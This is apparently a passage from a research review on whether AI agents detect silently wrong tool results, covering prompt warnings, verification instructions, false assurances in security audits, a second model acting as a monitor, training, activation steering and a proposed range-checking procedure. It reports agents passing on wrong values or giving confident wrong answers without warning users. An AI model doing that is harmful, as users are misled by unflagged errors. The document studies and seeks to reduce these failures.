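In their 2024 experiments with a broken calculator, Sun and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and that the model should verify its output. The second was the disclaimer with a confidence score. The third was a checklist for whether the sign, magnitude, last digit and all the digits were correct. The table shows how often the models got the right answer with the broken calculator when they reasoned step by step.

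| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Disclaimer and score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The disclaimer raised the average from 63% to 78%, and the weaker models gained most. The checklist did no better (77%), although it covered exactly the kinds of error the researchers had planted. The gains seem to have come more from giving these models a reason to doubt the calculator than from telling them what to look for.

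The confidence scores didn't help more than the disclaimer alone either, even though the researchers had calculated them from the difference between the displayed answer and the correct one. That made them better than anything a real calculator could provide.

When the models only had to accept or reject an output, the warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs. The gains from the warnings on older models may not apply to current agents.

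A similar instruction made almost no difference in longer tasks. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models treated silent faults as a problem in 59.6% of trials with this instruction and 60.6% without it. A general instruction to check may be harder to follow when the agent also has to keep track of a plan. But Kraishan tried only one sentence on one family of models, so a different wording might work.

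### Compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues gave six models more specific instructions for handling a suspicious result. They told each model to compare the result with its prior knowledge and the constraints of the task, and to verify a conflicting result by using the tool again in a different way. In the search test, for example, the model had to write a substantially different query to look for independent evidence against the first result. It also had to disclose any conflict and explain the basis for its answer.

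The table shows how often agents accepted wrong results, with their accuracy on correct results in brackets.

| Instruction | Code executor | Web search | Summaries by a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% (99.8%) | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) |
| Compare | 31.2% (100.0%) | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) |
| Verify | 30.4% (99.9%) | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) |
| Disclose | 38.6% (99.9%) | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) |

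With the code executor, comparing and verifying each prevented a little under a quarter of the acceptances of wrong results without reducing accuracy on correct ones. But the best instruction depended on the model. Verifying cut GPT-5.4 nano's acceptance rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while comparing only cut it to 53.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, comparing cut the rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, while verifying only cut it to 41.3%. Neither instruction helped Gemma 4 31B or Muse Glimmer, which already accepted relatively few wrong results.

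Verifying also worked much better on problems that are easy to check. It reduced acceptance from 21.6% to 8.0% for additions, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms.

In the search test, the instruction to compare lowered average accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points. Almost all of that drop came from one model, Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Qwen also came across the planted false answer in 204 of 418 runs with this instruction, compared with 381 when it had to verify. It may have answered many questions from memory, which was often wrong, instead of searching.

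The table overstates the benefit of both instructions in the search test, because the instructions changed which questions led agents to see the false answer. On questions where agents saw the false answer both with and without the instruction, the instruction to compare reduced acceptance by 5.3 points and the instruction to verify reduced it by 4.0 points.

Asking agents to disclose conflicts hardly changed how often they accepted wrong results. However, the acceptance rate doesn't include warnings, so an agent that gave the wrong value but told the user about the conflict would still count as accepting it.

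### False assurances and false alarms

*Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested whether models check a tool's output equally when it reports that something is fine and when it reports that something is wrong. The models had to judge whether a function (a self-contained piece of a program) had a security flaw. Each function came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. An analysis tool supplied notes listing the safety checks the code ran before each risky operation and any that were missing.

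The researchers planted two kinds of false note: false assurances that the flawed version contained a check it lacked, and false alarms that the fixed version lacked a check it contained. A false alarm here is the tool's mistake, not a user's doubt about a correct result. The models could refute most of these notes by reading the code. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, but line 12 only ended the function.

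The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so both kinds of note gave the models equal reason to look at the relevant code. They ran 16,572 audits on functions from 916 pairs, using 11 model configurations from four companies.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. Given false assurances, one model, deepseek-chat, identified 64% of flawed functions, down from 75%. False alarms raised its accuracy at recognising fixed functions from 67% to 79%. They seem to have prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found.

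Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because a model that calls nearly every function flawed has little room to be swayed by a false alarm. The researchers therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)

The difference between the two shifts is positive if models follow assurances more than alarms. The researchers developed this measure on four model configurations, wrote down their prediction, and then tested it on seven new models. The average assurance shift was 0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06. The difference was 0.16, allowing for rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer flaws when they saw false assurances, losing 13 to 19 points.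 False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 configurations.

Models seem to miss false assurances mainly because they don't check them, rather than because they can't. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When its only task was to check the tool's claims, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing checks, so its checking was unreliable.

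Not every model follows this pattern. One called qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms (45% compared with 36%).

A silent fault in a calculator is more like a false assurance than a false alarm, because a normal-looking number gives the user no reason to check further. This may partly explain why agents are much better at noticing error messages than wrong values.

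### Answering first and checking separately

The researchers tried eight ways of making deepseek-chat more careful about false assurances. The table shows how much each one raised the model's accuracy on flawed functions. They then retested the two most promising changes on functions they had not used before.

| Change | Gain in first test | Gain on new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note | 11 points (not significant) | – |
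| Remove all assurances | None | – |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | None | – |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | 18 points | About 8 points (not significant) |
| Check the notes in a separate call and hide the refuted ones | 6 points | – |
| Check the notes in a separate call and show which ones it refuted | 13 points | 12 points |
| Audit the code before seeing the notes | 5 points | – |
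| Audit first, then see the notes with the results of a separate check | 6 points | – |

The audit-first version is the closest test of the commit-first procedure. The model gave a verdict without any notes, then saw the notes and could revise it. The researchers also told the model that the tool was sometimes wrong, and to keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a reason to change. Even with this extra help, the gain was only 5 points. They tested this version with one model and did not repeat the test on new functions.

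Committing to an answer first can help only when that answer is right. Without notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the flawed functions in the study's main set, so it often had no correct verdict to keep. The procedure could work better for arithmetic, because the models in Yang and colleagues' test solved 85% of the problems without a tool. Sun and colleagues suggested an arithmetic version in which the model works out its own answer and then compares it with the tool's in a second call, but they left this to future work.

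Auditing first was also the only change that made true notes measurably useful. With it, accuracy rose by 5 points when the model saw all of the true notes. In the study's main test, true notes had raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

Checking the claims in a separate call before the audit was more successful. That call compared each claim with the code, quoted the line that settled the question, and marked the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing model then received the notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. The researchers had specified this test in advance.

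With the same procedure, qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be chance. When the notes were true, the share of flaws qwen-plus found fell by 5 percentage points, which could also be chance. Separate checking also doubles the number of calls, so applying it to every tool result would be expensive.

Telling the model which claims were wrong worked better than hiding those claims or printing the relevant line of code, even though that line contradicted the false note. An agent may therefore need to be told explicitly that a result has failed a check, because it can overlook a visible contradiction.

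The failed attempt to present assurances as claims to verify had been the best of four changes on 83 functions, with a gain that looked very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001 after correction for the number of comparisons). The gain more than halved on 66 new functions. Researchers who choose the best of several prompts on a small set of problems are likely to pick one that was partly lucky, so any prompt tested on only one set could do worse on new problems.

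### A second model as a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues tested a closer equivalent of asking a second person by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor the four agents from their fault tests. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice.

Before the agent finished, ordinary code checked whether the main values in its answer appeared in the tool results, and recalculated totals, averages and counts where it could. The monitoring model then checked only whether the agent had answered the right question. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

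The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% in runs with a fault and reduced the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the monitor was a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may have come from its advice about how to do the task. The two Llama agents, which had the lowest scores without a monitor, gained most. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer confident wrong answers, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

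Seven of the nine fault types came with an explicit error, such as a time-out or denied permission. The fault most like a silent one returned only part of the data. For this fault, the monitor reduced confident wrong answers from 38.3% to only 32.1%, and the coded checks alone did not reduce them at all. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because there was no error message to trigger it.

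One agent, for example, received only half the rows in a table. It added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Adding the same rows again would give $32,000 again. To catch this error, the monitor would have needed to know how many rows to expect.

An early version of the monitor also shows why the final checks relied mainly on code. In that version, a language model judged whether the agent had made up its answer. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, so it rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones.

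Telling agents never to invent a value reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help when the data was incomplete. An agent can't follow this instruction if it doesn't know something is missing. Letting agents reason before acting did help with incomplete data. Without this step, confident wrong answers rose from 38% to 52% when data was incomplete, and from 17.3% to 25.6% overall.

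### Labels, training and changes inside the model

Yang and colleagues tested the other remedies, mostly on web search. When they labelled false search results as having low reliability and told agents to consider the label, acceptance fell by 4.0 points. A high-reliability label made no detectable difference with the same instruction, and neither label had a significant effect without it. They labelled only false results, so the test doesn't show how many correct results agents would reject because of a low-reliability label.

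Training was even less reliable. One method rewarded three models for preferring a response that resisted a false search result over one that accepted it. This lowered acceptance of false results by 1 to 5 points, and only the largest reduction clearly exceeded what chance would produce. Accuracy on correct results fell by up to 2 points.

Another method was to train the models to imitate successful examples, including 64 in which a model had resisted a false result. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B accepted false results more often, by about 10 points, and its accuracy on correct results fell by 9 points. This may be partly because a different model, Qwen3 30B, had written all the examples. The training sets were also small, so these results don't rule out better methods.

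Seeing an aid fail once made a large difference for people. Training a model on wrong results is only loosely equivalent, because it happens before the task begins. A closer test would let the agent discover a fault early in a task and measure whether it checked the same tool more carefully afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also changed the internal activity of three models during arithmetic tasks. They measured how a model's activity differed between runs with wrong results and runs with correct ones, then added some of that difference to its activity as it worked. Adding a small amount cut Qwen3 30B's acceptance of wrong results from 58% to 45% without affecting its accuracy on correct results. Adding a large amount cut acceptance to 3%, but accuracy on correct results fell from 100% to 10%. The small amount did little to reduce acceptance in the other two models.

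### Why repeating the call is not a check

When a result looks odd, the simplest response is to call the tool again. This is sensible after some faults that produce an error. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a second call succeeded half the time after a time-out, a network error or a locked database. But a second call gives only weak evidence of whether a tool has failed silently, because a tool that is wrong for a lasting reason will return the same wrong value.

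Let *f* be the probability that the result is wrong before the second call, and *q* the share of faults that would produce the same wrong value again. Suppose that a working tool always repeats its answer. If the second result matches the first, the probability that both are wrong is

*fq* / (*fq* + 1 − *f*).

This equals *f* if every fault persists (*q* = 1), as in Yang and colleagues' code-executor test, and the second call then adds no evidence. If an earlier check has raised the probability of a fault to 50% and nine in ten faults persist, a matching result lowers that probability only to about 47%.

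A different call to the same tool can still be useful if the agent already knows the correct answer, such as asking the executor to print 1. A correct result doesn't prove that the tool's other results are right, since some faults affect only certain operations.

### An estimation check for an agent

An agent could combine the human habit of estimating with the methods that worked best in these experiments. None of the five studies tested the procedure proposed below, or whether agents catch more faults if they record a range before calling a tool.

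1. **Record a range before the call.** The agent uses only the question to work out limits for the answer, along with its sign and units. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it can calculate that 12 × 500 = 6,000 and 12 × 600 = 7,200, so the answer must be between 500 and 600.
2. **Compare the result with the range.** Ordinary code in the program that runs the agent makes the comparison, so it doesn't depend on the agent's attention. If the tool returns 648, the result fails.
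3. **Recompute by an independent route.** The agent checks its limits and works out the answer without the suspect tool. Here 12 × 563 = 6,756, which leaves 10, so the answer is about 563.83.
4. **Settle the conflict or report it.** If the new answer matches the tool's, the range was probably wrong and the agent keeps the result. If the new answer falls inside the range, the agent uses it and tells the user that the tool disagreed. Otherwise, it reports the conflicting values and explains that it could not settle the question.

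The agent should recompute the result in a separate call that does not include the tool's answer. Kawada and Kellis found that seeing a wrong answer shifts models' answers towards it, so an agent that can see 648 while recalculating may not produce independent evidence.

A range is most useful for catching large errors. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, the agents accepted about a quarter of the larger errors. A range that contains the correct answer, and whose upper limit is no more than twice its lower limit, excludes all the larger errors in that test.

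Small errors are harder to catch. About half of the smaller errors in the same test had the wrong sign, and half of the others changed the answer by a factor of more than 1.1. Catching both groups would expose about 75% of the smaller errors. This could help GPT-5.4 nano considerably, but Muse Glimmer already accepted very few of these errors. If the tool returned 570 instead of 563.83, the agent would accept it because 570 is between 500 and 600.

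Agents can also find ranges for operations whose results they rarely question, such as logarithms. For the logarithm of 500 in base 7, an agent can calculate that 7³ is 343 and 7⁴ is 2,401, so the answer must be between 3 and 4. The correct answer is about 3.19, so checking against this range would catch any result more than about 25% too high or 6% too low.

The same idea applies to some data tasks. Before reading a table, an agent could ask the database how many rows it contains, then compare that number with how many it receives. This could have exposed the missing half of the revenue table, unless the fault also affected the count. A question such as who holds an office has no numerical range, so the agent would have to look for a source that doesn't rely on the first one.

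### Noticing has to lead to an action

The procedure requires recomputing after every failed comparison because agents can notice a problem and still pass on the wrong value without a warning, as Qwen3 30B did in the arithmetic test. A prompt that only makes an agent more suspicious might not stop it from doing this.

Kraishan's results also suggest that noticing a fault is not enough to ensure recovery. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovering the task were about 1.5 times as high when the agent treated the result as a problem. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the figure fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore arise because models that notice more faults are also better at recovering.

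To make the action binding, the program that runs the agent could withhold the final answer until the agent has resolved the conflict or reported it in the answer. Recomputing is a better automatic response than rejecting the result, because many failed comparisons will be false alarms. Suppose that 1% of results are wrong, and that the range excludes 75% of those and 2% of correct results. In 1,000 calls, about 7 or 8 wrong results and 20 correct ones would fall outside the range. If the agent rejected them all, it would discard more than twice as many correct results as wrong ones. If it recomputed them, it would do about 27 extra calculations and could keep most of the correct results.

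Researchers could test the procedure by comparing it with an agent that solves every problem a second time without the tool. If that agent caught more faults with a similar amount of computation, recording a range would not be worthwhile. The test should use problems that were not used to design the prompts, and it should measure how often the agent accepts wrong tool results and how accurate it is when the tool is correct.
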